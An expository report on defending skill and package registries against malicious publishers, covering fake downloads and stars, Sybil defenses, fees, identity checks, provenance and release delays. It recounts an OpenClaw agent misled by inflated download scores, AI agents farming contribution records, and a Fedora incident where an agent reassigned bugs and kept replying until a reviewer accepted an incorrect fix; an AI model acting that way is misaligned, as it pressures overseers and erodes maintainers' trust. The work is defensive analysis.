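*AgentGuard* (2026) tests this idea on packages whose names imitate other packages' names. One version of its detector used metadata that an attacker could forge, and another replaced that metadata with time-based signals. On two test collections, the first version had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.74, and the second had 0.91 and 0.74. Forging the metadata didn't affect the second version, but this was certain in advance because that version didn't use it. Like Katyal's test of bot detectors, the test left out attackers who wait. The full detector, which also examined the packages'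 contents, scored highest, at 0.93 and 0.80. *ConfuGuard* (2025), which describes a similar detector, makes the more modest claim that using metadata raises an attacker's costs.

### Buying popularity

Attackers can also inflate the numbers that users see. *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company Silverfort got one of its own skills to first place in the skill's ClawHub category in March 2026. The skill connected agents to Outlook email and calendars, but also sent the user's name and computer address to Silverfort. ClawHub did not identify it as malicious.

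ClawHub normally counts at most one download of a skill per hour from the same user or internet address. But a function that its programmers had left open to the public raised the count without any checks. Silverfort used this function to request more than 20,000 downloads of a skill, which reached the top of the search results in its category within minutes. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. Some people probably ran it more than once, so it probably had fewer than 3,900 users.

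Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose Silverfort's skill and gave the skill's high score as the reason. ClawHub's search calculated that score partly from downloads, so the fake downloads misled the agent as well as people.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in under 24 hours, but an attacker can still create downloads from many addresses. If the hourly limit were the only obstacle, each address could add 24 downloads a day to a skill. An attacker would then need about 120 addresses to add 20,000 downloads in a week, and only 22 to reach 515, the median for a listing, in one day. A spammer's network of infected home computers has far more addresses than that.

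*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for two patterns in GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 to measure the black market for stars. The first was an account that starred one project and then did almost nothing else. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which at least half of the accounts starred each project within the same 30 days. Sellers promise quick delivery, so the accounts they control often star the same projects around the same time.

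The search found about six million suspected fake stars. The researchers then discarded projects without a clear burst of these stars, leaving 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. Nearly 17% of projects that gained 50 or more stars in July 2024 had used fake ones.

He and colleagues couldn't confirm individual fakes, so they checked how many of the flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub.

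| | Flagged, since deleted | Random comparison, since deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 90% | 5% |
| Accounts | 57% | 4% |

The large gaps suggest that most flagged projects were abusive, though GitHub may have deleted some for copyright reasons. In a check on recall, the method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in the Stargazers Ghost Network, the malware group described earlier.

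Account age would not have exposed many of the sellers. Accounts that the researchers flagged for acting together had been active about as long as ordinary accounts that star projects. Around 15% of the accounts in the campaigns also uploaded code and created projects, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether these accounts belonged to real people.

Fake stars were followed by little extra genuine interest. In the researchers' statistical model, a project that doubled its real stars in one month could expect about 29% more new real stars the next month. Doubling its fake stars was associated with about 5% more, and the association turned negative after two months. These associations don't establish that the fake stars caused either change. The later negative association hardly matters for malware, because 84% of the flagged projects were active for fewer than ten days.

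A registry could search for the same patterns, but an attacker who isn't reselling stars leaves less evidence. Sixty accounts that star one malicious skill and a few popular ones at random times would not form a group around ten projects. They wouldn't match the other pattern either if each had done more than star one skill.

### Contribution records built by AI agents

A record of accepted contributions looks harder to fake than stars, because another programmer has to read and approve each change. Most project owners judge a contributor partly by this record, and a registry could do the same. AI agents are now reducing the work needed to build such a record.

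In February 2026 the programmer Nolan Lawson received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on PouchDB, a database he maintains. It said it had at least six accepted contributions to OpenClaw. That record was at most three months old, because OpenClaw had started only in November 2025. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Lawson's employer, Socket, warned that agents could use such "reputation farming" to prepare attacks on important projects. The agent's known contributions were harmless and had passed human review, so the warning is about what its operator, or someone else using the same method, could do later.

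OpenClaw's maintainers saw people cheat in simpler ways. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Vincent Koc says that people copied other contributors' proposed changes to build credibility. The project displayed badges showing how many changes each person had merged, and the maintainers treated these as a sign of trust. Some contributors used automated tools to produce proposals and had hundreds open at once.

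The cost of a record now depends mostly on how many attempts it takes. If each attempt costs *x*, maintainers accept a share *a* of them, and the attacker wants *m* accepted contributions, the total cost is

*mx*/*a*.

To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose an agent's attempt at a contribution costs $2, maintainers accept one attempt in five, and a person needs four hours for each accepted contribution. Ten accepted contributions would then take an agent 50 attempts and cost $100, while a person would have to work for 40 hours. If the busiest ClawHavoc account had needed ten accepted contributions, the $100 would have added about 15 cents to the cost of each of its 677 skills.

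A registry that rewarded contributions would encourage attackers, and honest newcomers in a hurry, to flood other people's projects with proposals. Much of the work would fall on the maintainers who review them. At ten minutes each, 50 proposals would take more than eight hours to review.

OpenClaw's maintainers now give more weight to evidence of how a contributor worked, such as screenshots, test results and transcripts of conversations with an agent. This evidence helps them find people who understand their own proposals, but it is a weaker check against a determined attacker, because a language model that can write the code can probably write a believable transcript too.

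An agent can also use a contributor's existing record. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that in May 2026 a developer of Fedora, a version of Linux, discovered that an agent had been working through a contributor's account. The agent reassigned bug reports, wrote unhelpful replies and proposed changes to several other projects, some of which accepted them. According to a complaint on Fedora's mailing list, the account had wrongly assigned dozens of bug reports to itself.

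The agent also proposed an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. A maintainer objected, but the agent kept replying until the maintainer accepted it. According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, which describes the contributor's account as compromised, the team later undid the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release. LinuxSecurity's *Fedora AI Contributor Incident Highlights New Open Source Risks* notes that there is no evidence of malware or a backdoor. The case still shows that someone can use an agent to wear down a reviewer with persistent replies, and that each approval obtained this way improves the account's record.

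### Endorsement by existing members

An attacker who needs endorsements can create any number of fake accounts and have them vouch for one another, but links to honest people are harder to get. Two research methods, SybilGuard and SybilRank, use the scarcity of those links to limit how many fake accounts an attacker can bring in.

Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed SybilGuard, a defense against fake accounts, in 2006. Each account has a route that follows links from one member to the next, and an existing member accepts a newcomer only if their routes cross. Routes that start among the fake accounts can reach the honest members only through the few links between the two groups. Routes that enter by the same link follow the same path afterwards, so thousands of fake accounts behind one link gain few new paths.

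SybilRank, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2012, ranks accounts by passing trust along the links:

1. The operator checks a few accounts by hand and gives them a fixed amount of trust.
2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its contacts.
3. After a small number of rounds, the operator stops and divides each account's trust by its number of contacts.
4. Accounts with the lowest results are the most likely to be fake.

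Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are honest, and the operator has checked Ana. Ana knows Ben and Cleo, who also know each other, and both know Dev. An attacker runs three fake accounts, X, Y and Z, which all endorse one another. The only connection between the two groups is a link to X that Dev was fooled into making.

Ana starts with 54 points. After one round, Ben and Cleo have 27 each. After two, Ana and Dev have 18 each and Ben and Cleo have 9 each. In the third round, Dev passes 6 points to X, the first points to reach the attacker. After the fourth round, Ana has 12, Ben and Cleo have 11 each, Dev has 14, and the three fakes have 2 each. The middle column below shows these totals divided by each account's number of links. The last column shows the result if Ana is also fooled into linking to X.

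| Account | Score with one link to the fakes | Score if Ana also links to X |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Ben | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Cleo | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Dev | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| X (fake) | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Y (fake) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Z (fake) | 1.0 | 2.5 |

In the middle column, every honest account scores well above every fake. More fakes wouldn't help the attacker much. If X had 100 fakes behind it instead of two, the whole group would hold about eight points, or less than a tenth of a point each. The operator has to stop after a few rounds because every account would end up with a score of three if the trust kept flowing.

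Cao and colleagues tested the method at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and found that about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. The method works best when honest members are well connected to one another, which skill publishers may not be. Someone who wrote one useful skill alone may have no links to other publishers, and would then rank below the fakes in the example.

The links also need to be hard to obtain. Anyone can follow anyone on GitHub, so a registry would have to use a stronger link, such as a personal endorsement that puts the endorser's own standing at risk.

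### Vouching in open-source projects

Some open-source projects have begun to require endorsements because they receive so many poor contributions made with AI tools. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released *Vouch*, a tool that requires newcomers to find someone to vouch for them before they can contribute to the parts of a project it has chosen to protect. Members can also block people by denouncing them. Each project decides who gets vouched for and how, according to Hashimoto (quoted in Willison, 2026).

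Vouch keeps its list in a plain text file. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can combine their lists, so if one project trusts a contributor, others could accept them too. Honest people would not have to ask each project separately, but an attacker could get endorsed by the most careless project and use that endorsement across the network.

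Restricting who may vouch for newcomers can greatly slow the spread of fake accounts. If every accepted member could vouch for five newcomers a month, one fake account could become six after a month, 36 after two and 216 after three, without the attacker fooling anyone else. Vouch avoids this by basing the right to vouch on a person's permissions on the project. In a later version, mitchellh added an optional separate list of people who may vouch for others. With such a list, an attacker who wants ten accounts has to convince someone on it ten times.

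Endorsements can also depend on popularity counts. In *Show HN*, the programmer rosslazer announced a public index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to endorsements from projects with many stars. Rosslazer planned next to let projects approve contributors automatically from the index. If the index worked this way, an attacker could create a project, buy stars for it and use it to vouch for fake accounts, all for the price of the stars.

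### When a trusted member is fooled or bought

In the last column of the earlier table, an attacker has deceived one well-placed person, Ana, into linking to X. The fakes Y and Z then score 2.5 each, above the honest Ben and Cleo. The operator had correctly verified Ana's identity, but the method also relies on her judgement about other people, which nobody had checked.

Buying an account is simpler still. If Dev sold their account to the attacker, the graph would not change and the account would keep its score of 4.7. The attacker could then immediately publish a malicious skill under an endorsed identity. The XZ Utils attacker also exploited a trusted member, by earning a maintainer's confidence over more than two years.

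The mathematical limits allow more fake accounts than a registry can tolerate. In a well-connected network of *n* honest accounts, the number of fakes that can get in through each link to an honest member grows roughly in proportion to log *n* for SybilRank and √*n* log *n* for SybilGuard. For 100,000 publishers, ignoring constant factors, that is about a dozen fakes per link for SybilRank and several thousand for SybilGuard. ClawHavoc needed only 12 accounts, so fooling one member might have been enough to get them all in. A social network with a million fakes can tolerate missing a few dozen, but a single malicious publisher that a registry misses can release hundreds of malicious skills.

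A registry could reduce the damage by suspending a member's right to vouch whenever someone they had endorsed published malware. Members would then have a reason to check newcomers more carefully, but honest members might also stop vouching for strangers, which would shut out the newcomers who most need help. Suspension would also do little to deter someone who buys an account to use once.

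## Verified names, fees and legal identity

Endorsement relies on a registry's members to judge one another. A registry can also ask publishers for something harder to get than an account, such as control of a name that people recognise, a sum of money or proof of legal identity. How much each requirement hampers attackers depends mostly on what they have to replace after a ban.

### Control of a name

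The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, puts the publisher's GitHub username or internet domain into every server's name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher who uses a domain creates a cryptographic key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. To log in, the publisher signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key.

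The registry used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name, but now accepts only its owners. The change matters because, as the Model Context Protocol guide to automated publishing warns, a single login token for an organisation can overwrite every server under its name.

The MCP Registry's rules would have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp, the npm package that copied its users' emails, from using a name beginning with Postmark's domain. The publisher could still have used a name like io.github.phanpak/postmark-mcp, and a user in a hurry might not have noticed the difference.

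The look-alike address that the Paperclip attacker registered would also pass the check. A lapsed domain would pass too, because its new owner can publish a new key. The registry accepts any valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a leaked key keeps working until the owner deletes it. To return after a ban, an attacker needs only another free GitHub account or another cheap domain.

ClawHub requires a plugin's package name to begin with its owner's name, but this protects a name only if the right owner already holds it. According to OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, unrelated accounts published 23 plugins under @openclaw and @clawhub because the registry had not properly reserved those names. The plugins' code was not necessarily malicious, and ClawHub tightened its controls after the disclosure. ClawHub also rejects topic labels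 such as "official", "trusted" and "verified", so publishers can't give them to their own plugins.

People who find a stranger using their project's name can ask ClawHub's staff to step in. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the evidence that helps, including a project's history on GitHub, control of a domain, ownership of the same name on npm or PyPI, and trademarks. Staff may transfer, rename or hide the disputed listing, or decline the request. By then, users may already have installed the impostor's plugin. According to OpenClaw, banned publishers can no longer use any ClawHub tokens and may lose their listings too. To start again, they need a new name and another GitHub account at least 14 days old.

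According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), publishers in its catalogue of VS Code extensions get a verified badge only after Microsoft has confirmed their domain, and only if the domain and their extensions have been in good standing for at least six months. An attacker who wants the badge therefore has to keep a harmless extension online for half a year, where anyone can examine it. But one person can prepare several at once, and publishers don't need the badge to publish. ShadyPanda's oldest browser extensions, which stayed harmless for about five years, would have met the six-month condition.

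Removal from this marketplace hurts an attacker more than removal from most registries, because VS Code also uninstalls the extension from computers that already have it. The attacker keeps any stolen passwords but can no longer send those users an update. Microsoft removed 110 extensions between January and early June 2025, after reviewing 136 for malicious code.

The code editor Cursor also requires a domain for its verified mark. In *Python Extension verification request*, Nethanel applied for the mark with a GitHub account as identification and was told that the publisher needed a custom domain, and that the website and the extension's listing had to link to each other. Companies can do this in minutes, but a student without a website would have to buy a domain first.

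### Fees and deposits

In the earlier cost model, an attacker profits when the price of an account divided by the number of items it publishes, *p*/*n*, is less than the average gain per item, *g*. A fee *F* changes this condition to

(*p* + *F*)/*n* < *g*.

A full Android developer account costs $25, according to daily.dev's *F-Droid says Google's Android developer verification plan is an 'existential' threat*. If ClawHub had charged the same, the 12 ClawHavoc accounts would have cost $300, or about 25 cents for each of their 1,184 skills. An honest author with one skill would have paid $25.

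A deposit can be much larger than a fee, because honest publishers get it back. Let *D* be the deposit and *q* the probability that the registry catches an attacker before returning it. The attacker then profits when

(*p* + *qD*)/*n* < *g*.

The table shows the cost per malicious skill for an attacker who pays $20 for each account. The last row assumes the registry always catches the attacker in time.

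| Cost of one account | 1 skill | 5 skills | 99 skills | 677 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20, no fee | $20 | $4 | $0.20 | $0.03 |
| $20 and a $25 fee | $45 | $9 | $0.45 | $0.07 |
| $20 and a $500 deposit | $520 | $104 | $5.25 | $0.77 |

Even a $500 deposit would have added less than a dollar to the cost of each skill from the busiest ClawHavoc account. If scanners caught the account after five skills, the deposit would add much more, bringing the average cost per skill to $104. That average would fall to $44 if the registry caught only 40% of attackers in time.

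The registry should also hold the deposit until some months after the publisher's last release. If ClawHub returned it after 90 days of good behaviour, an attacker could wait, collect the money and then attack. Six months would have been enough in the Paperclip case, where researchers found the malicious skills after three weeks. It would have been too short for ShadyPanda, which went undetected for about 17 months after its malicious update, unless the group released something else in the meantime.

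Locking up $500 for a year costs an honest publisher about $25 in lost interest at 5%, the same as Google's fee. Someone who doesn't have $500 can't publish. If the registry wrongly banned one honest publisher in 1,000, the average loss would be 50 cents per honest publisher, but each one banned would lose the full $500.

Someone who hijacks a publisher's account pays no deposit, and seizing the deposit after the attack would punish the publisher whose account was stolen. If the registry refunded publishers who reported a theft, attackers could use their own accounts and then claim that someone had stolen them, just as credit fraudsters claim identity theft after running up debts they never meant to repay.

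A fixed deposit also deters attackers less as a skill gains users. The registry could ask for more as installs grow, such as one cent per install. The owner of a skill with 300,000 installs would then deposit $3,000. An attacker who expected to earn more than a cent per install would still profit, while few honest people would lock up $3,000 to give software away.

### Legal identity on Android

Google now requires proof of legal identity from most people who distribute Android apps widely. According to Google's *Elevating Android together*, developers must verify their legal name, address, email address and phone number. An organisation must also verify its website and supply a D-U-N-S number, a business identifier from Dun & Bradstreet. People opening a personal account must provide a government identity document unless Google has already verified their payment details, according to Google's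 *Verify your Android developer identity information*.

The developer then registers each app by uploading a copy signed with a private key, which links the app to the account. Google estimates that registering an app takes less than ten minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Gathering the documents can take longer. A D-U-N-S number is free but can take more than 30 days to arrive, according to a guide from Updraft, which offers app distribution tools.

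Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026. On 30 September the rule took effect for users of seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google will extend it to other countries from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps. Registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs, Pogorelec reports.

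*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes a check that runs on the phone. A system service, installed automatically on most Android devices, looks up whether a verified developer has registered the app. Once the requirement covers apps from every source, developers won't be able to avoid it by leaving Google's store. A skill registry can't extend its checks this way, because people can install skills directly from any code repository.

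Google argues that requiring identity verification makes it "much harder for malicious actors to quickly distribute another harmful app" after a takedown, according to TechRepublic's *Google to Require Identity Verification for Android App Developers*. A banned developer needs another identity that passes the checks and must pay another $25. The police can ask Google for the name and address of a criminal who registered with their own papers, but a criminal who used somebody else's papers loses only what they paid for them.

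Students and hobbyists can open a limited account with no fee or identity document, and share their apps with up to 50 devices. An attacker would need 200 of these accounts to reach 10,000 phones, and each phone's owner would have to authorise the app. A skill registry could give unverified newcomers a similar allowance, which would hinder bulk attackers but not someone who wants to break into one particular company.

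Users can also choose to accept apps from unverified developers. They turn on a setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). The wait is meant to protect people whom a scammer is coaching over the phone. Programmers can skip it by installing an app from a computer with a tool called adb.

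### Identity and safety

Neither of Google's two steps examines what an app does. Verification shows who registered the app, and the signature shows that a release came from someone holding the registered key. The postmark-mcp publisher, whom Koi Security described as a software engineer using a real name, might well have passed both. Postmark's lawyers or the police would have known whom to look for, but only after the emails had leaked.

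To justify the scheme, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) cites an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside an official store) than on Google Play. That doesn't show how much identity checks achieve, because Google also reviews apps before they appear on Play, and people who spread malware have good reason to go elsewhere. Comparing malware in the four countries before and after 30 September would give stronger evidence.

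Treating a verified identity as a sign of safety also gives criminals a reason to buy one. SmartScreen is the part of Windows that warns people about unfamiliar programs. When Kozák, Kwon and colleagues studied it in 2017, a program started with a good reputation if its publisher had passed a stricter identity check. A registry would create the same incentive if it ranked skills from verified publishers higher or scanned those skills less thoroughly.

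### The trade in signing certificates

SmartScreen identified a publisher by its code-signing certificate, a digital document that links a signing key to a named publisher. Companies called certificate authorities check who the publisher is before they issue a certificate, and they check more strictly for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate.

*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) identified four leading sellers of certificates through a search of 28 forums and dozens of other websites. Over 104 days of observation, one seller's web shop obtained a new certificate about every two days and took in $16,150. If it sold all of the roughly 52 certificates, the average price was about $310.

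They also collected 14,221 samples of signed malware, which carried 1,163 different certificates. Among the samples with a trusted timestamp, attackers had used about 45% of the certificates within a month of issue. Thieves would struggle to steal a steady supply of such new certificates, so the researchers concluded that most came from sellers who had obtained them from certificate authorities. An earlier study had found that attackers mostly used stolen certificates between 2003 and 2014. The evidence for a shift from stolen to purchased certificates is indirect, because the researchers bought none themselves and could link only five of the certificates in the malware to the shop.

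A seller can get a certificate by impersonating a real company or by setting up a shell company, which exists only on paper. A shell company may pass the certificate authority's check even when the check works as intended, because the company is legally real and its documents are genuine. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry body that sets rules for certificates, has discussed which checks could distinguish shell companies from legitimate ones.

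The same discussion covered a proposal to shorten the life of certificates, so that impostors would have to pass the checks more often. According to field data from one participant, about 95% of abused certificates were already valid for only a year. Honest businesses often pay for three years, but attackers don't, because they expect the authority to cancel their certificates. A one-year limit for everyone would remove a clue that helps tell them apart.

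Certificates are still widely abused. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues identified 43,286 abused certificates from 46 authorities, covering publishers in 114 countries. Some attackers held several certificates under similar identities, so they could keep signing after an authority cancelled one. According to Conference Intel's summary of the researchers' talk, attackers also apply in countries with weaker identity checks. A registry that accepted identity papers from every country would have the same problem and need to compare each new publisher's details with those of banned publishers.

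Some sellers advertise the country their certificates come from. According to *P wave of malicious code signing*, the seller Balamut Service offered certificates from the Baltic states and the United Kingdom and priced them by type and issuing authority. The price list below combines the prices given earlier with those of the cheapest and most trusted signing certificates in Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise* (2018).

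| What the attacker pays for | Price | Multiple of the aged account's price |
|---|---|---|
| Internet domain, 2012 | $8–12 | About 0.5 |
| Old X account, 2026 | $20 | 1 |
| Full Android account, 2026 | $25 and papers that pass | More than 1.25 |
| Standard signing certificate, 2018 | $299 | 15 |
| EV certificate with a SmartScreen reputation, 2018 | $1,599 | 80 |

These prices are for different goods in different years, and some are only asking prices. Still, the most trusted certificate cost about 80 times as much as an aged account. According to Security Affairs, it cost 230% more than a genuine one, which would put the genuine price at about $485. Criminals paid the difference, roughly $1,100, to have someone else get past the identity check and build up the reputation.

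That is a real obstacle, but a campaign like ClawHavoc could have afforded the certificates. Twelve at $310 each would have cost $3,720, or about $3 for each of the 1,184 skills, compared with 20 cents using $20 accounts. The one web shop would have needed about 24 days to obtain them.

Criminals trade verified developer accounts. Anyone who has passed an app store's checks can supply one by handing over the login, much as money mules hand over access to their bank accounts. The $25 fee probably sets a minimum price for a full Android account, and sellers will want more because their own name stays on the account when it spreads malware. Sellers who register with stolen identity documents avoid that risk, provided the check does not detect the theft.

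### Objections to Android's scheme and Google's reply

Fees and identity checks do the most harm to honest developers who can't pay or can't safely give their name. The digital rights group EFF points out that some volunteers publish under names that aren't on any government document. Others write software that puts them at risk, such as tools that help dissidents avoid surveillance, and a government could demand their details from Google. EFF expects many such people to stop making Android apps, and argues that a developer's driving licence has little to do with whether an app is safe.

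Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), an open letter with 54 listed signatories, mainly objects to the power that registration would give Google. Developers who distribute apps from their own websites would need Google's permission, and one decision by Google could shut them out of every channel. US sanctions and similar laws may prevent Google from registering developers in some countries. The signatories also fear that Google would learn what its competitors are building. They consider Android's existing protections sufficient, including app permissions and Google's malware scanner.

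F-Droid, a catalogue of about 5,000 open-source Android apps, has a more technical objection. Google's plan allows only one signature per app, according to daily.dev's summary, but F-Droid signs many apps with its own key, so its copy of an app can carry a different signature from the developer's.

Google's main reply is that anonymity lets attackers return after each takedown. Its concessions include the limited accounts, the option for experienced users and, according to its *Understanding Android developer verification*, an exemption for apps that an organisation distributes to devices it manages. Google has also published separate instructions for apps in open-source catalogues. Forsythe, who directs the work at Google, says the option for experienced users keeps "critical guardrails in place against social engineering scams for everyday users".

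These concessions address the complaint about hobbyists fairly well, since 50 devices are enough for a school project. They do less for a developer whose surveillance-avoidance tool has 100,000 users, who must either give Google a legal name or ask every user to go through the 24-hour process. Google still holds the identity records and can block a developer's apps everywhere.

A skill registry that required identity documents would face the same objections and have fewer resources to protect the data. If it used the anonymous one-per-person certificates that Friedman and Resnick proposed, it would hold no names for a thief to steal or a government to seize, but the police could not trace a malicious publisher through the certificate.

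## Checks on each release

Fees and identity papers make a publisher's account harder to get, but anyone who buys or steals one can still release whatever they like. A registry or an installer can instead judge each new version by the build process that produced it, how long it has been public, what its files contain and what has changed since the last version.

### How a build service vouches for a release

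Many projects publish through a build service such as GitHub Actions, whose machines run the project's build script and upload the result. The script used to need a long-lived publishing token, which a thief could copy. Trusted publishing replaces the token with proof of which script is running. Provenance adds a signed record of the source repository and build process behind the release. On npm the two can work together like this:

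1. The package's owner tells the registry once which repository and which script may publish the package.
2. When the script runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of identity that names the repository and the script.
3. The registry compares this statement with the owner's registration and accepts the upload if they match.
4. Sigstore, a public signing service, accepts the same kind of statement and issues a certificate that expires soon afterwards. The script uses it to sign the provenance record, so the project has no permanent signing key to lose.
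5. The program that installs the package reads the record and can compare it with those of earlier releases.

The certificate for a release of undici, a JavaScript library, lists the repository nodejs/undici, the script release.yml and the branch main. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found signed provenance on 51.4% of a sample of popular npm packages and 25.9% of a random sample.

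Provenance shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have put the line that copied users' emails in a public repository, built the package there and obtained a valid provenance record. Someone who buys a project could do the same, because they also get its repository and build script. Provenance is mainly useful against a hijacker who has stolen a token or an account but does not control the project's build.

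### The axios hijack and pnpm's rule

On 31 March 2026 an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to request data over the web. Some earlier axios releases had come through a trusted publisher, but the attacker's versions carried no evidence of this.

pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional rule against this kind of drop since November 2025. It ranks a trusted publisher above provenance and provenance above nothing. It then refuses any version whose evidence is weaker than the strongest evidence on any version published before it. Santos-Grueiro replayed the axios attack against the rule, which caught both malicious versions.

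The rule also blocks a legitimate axios release, version 0.30.3, which the maintainers published by hand for people still using an older series. The attacker's 0.30.4 followed it in the same series.

| | 0.30.3, from the maintainers | 0.30.4, from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing account | The same account | The same account |
| Provenance or trusted publisher | None | None |
| Email address on the account | The usual one | Changed by the attacker |
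| pnpm's rule | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Same rule, comparing only versions in the 0.30 series | Allows it | Allows it |

The two releases differ only in the email address, which the attacker could have left unchanged. A check that also compared addresses caught both malicious axios versions, but it raised 17 more alerts across 12 packages in the four samples that Santos-Grueiro collected.

Legitimate releases have weaker evidence of their origin than earlier ones often enough to be a nuisance. With the rule on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, or of 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. In a second sample of recently updated packages a week later, the figure was 9.2%. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In 2023 the maintainers of semver, which has about a billion downloads a week,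 fixed a security flaw in the current series and published the fix with provenance. A maintainer then released the fix for an older series by hand, without provenance, as version 6.3.1. pnpm refuses that version as a "possible package takeover", even though it is a security fix.

Users respond by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the rule on, and 994 of them exempt semver 6.3.1 by name. Another 290 exempt entire packages, which is riskier because someone who exempted all of axios to get 0.30.3 would also have let in 0.30.4.

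pnpm can also skip the check for releases older than a chosen age. No popular package failed at any limit from one day to a year, because every release that had caused a failure was at least 629 days old. This is an age rule that works fairly well, since an old release has been open to inspection for all that time.

### How many attacks the rule would catch

The rule only works if an earlier release had provenance or a trusted publisher. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised in npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. Only 289, or 17.5%, had either one before the attack. Two large campaigns account for about half of the 289, and without them the share is 9.3%. The share will probably rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing.

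Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to release 41 malicious versions on npm and PyPI. The rule flagged 17 of them, all from the five attacks on packages that had earlier evidence. None of these attackers seems to have tried to evade it, and 15 of the 17 versions could have passed:

- For 13 versions, the earlier releases had provenance but no trusted publisher. The rule checks that provenance exists and not which repository it names, so the attacker could have built the malicious version in a repository of their own.
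- The other two were the axios versions. The attacker controlled the npm account and could have registered a different trusted publisher.

A stricter check could compare the names in the signing certificates across releases. But the name includes the branch or release tag, which often changes with every version. Comparing the whole name raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases, while leaving out the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%. The check would catch a hijacker who signed from another repository, but not one who published without signing, because it skips releases without a certificate.

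Attackers can also break into the build. The advisories include 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that were published through each project's own trusted publisher, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

npm lets a package refuse all uploads that use a token. On the 41 reconstructed releases, this setting would have refused the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token and none of the 21 they published from a stolen account.

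ClawHub supports trusted publishing for plugins but still accepts tokens for them. OpenClaw's publishing guide advises keeping a token for first releases, releases triggered by a version tag, and emergencies. Its automated workflow for skills uses a stored token, and the guide doesn't describe trusted publishing for skills. Someone who copied a skill author's token could therefore publish a release that looks no different from the author's own.

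### Waiting before installing

A release delay blocks installation of a new version until it has been public for a set time. It would have stopped far more of the same 41 malicious releases than pnpm's rule did. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay 40. pnpm's rule flagged all five that outlasted one day, so combining it with a one-day delay would have stopped all 41.

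Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day delay by default, but it installs a younger version if no older one fits the request. The delay is strict only for users who set it themselves. Of 588 repositories that set both a delay and an age limit for pnpm's rule, 157 chose an age limit no longer than the delay, so any version old enough to install is already too old for the rule to check.

An age rule for accounts and a release delay both make people wait, but the release delay is much riskier for an attacker. A malicious release is public from its first minute, and security companies download new npm and PyPI packages to search them for malware, while an idle GitHub account gives them nothing to examine. The attacker also can't wait in advance, because the delay restarts with every new version. Someone who buys or hijacks a ten-year-old account faces the same delay as a newcomer.

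The delay works only if somebody finds the malware before the delay ends. Email greylisting delayed messages by only minutes, which didn't give blocklists enough time. The 41 releases also make short delays look more effective, because they come from documented attacks, mostly on popular packages that many people watch. The attackers described earlier who behaved well first were much harder to find. A 30-day delay would have kept out the postmark-mcp, GlassWorm and Paperclip attacks, and a 60-day delay would also have kept out event-stream and XZ Utils. Keeping out ShadyPanda's browser extensions would have required a delay of about 17 months.

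How quickly people find malware depends on how many are looking, which may be why the Paperclip attacker's skills stayed online almost three weeks longer than the same attacker's Python packages. ClawHub holds new releases back only until its automated checks finish. OpenClaw's publishing workflow waits 30 minutes by default for those checks, far less than the 3.1 hours that the typical hijacked package stayed online.

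If everybody waits, some attacks will take longer to find. Suppose that people who examine new releases without using them would find a problem after *E* days, and that ordinary users would notice it after *U* days of use. If every user waits *W* days, then

time to discovery = the smaller of *E* and *W* + *U*.

If everyone waits the same number of days before installing a release, users can't discover malicious code in time to protect one another, because none of them runs it until the wait ends. Ordinary use exposed both the XZ Utils backdoor and event-stream's malware. If everyone had waited 30 days to install those versions, the discoveries would probably have come up to 30 days later. A delay therefore helps only if professional reviewers, scanners or users who choose to install early find the problem before the wait ends.

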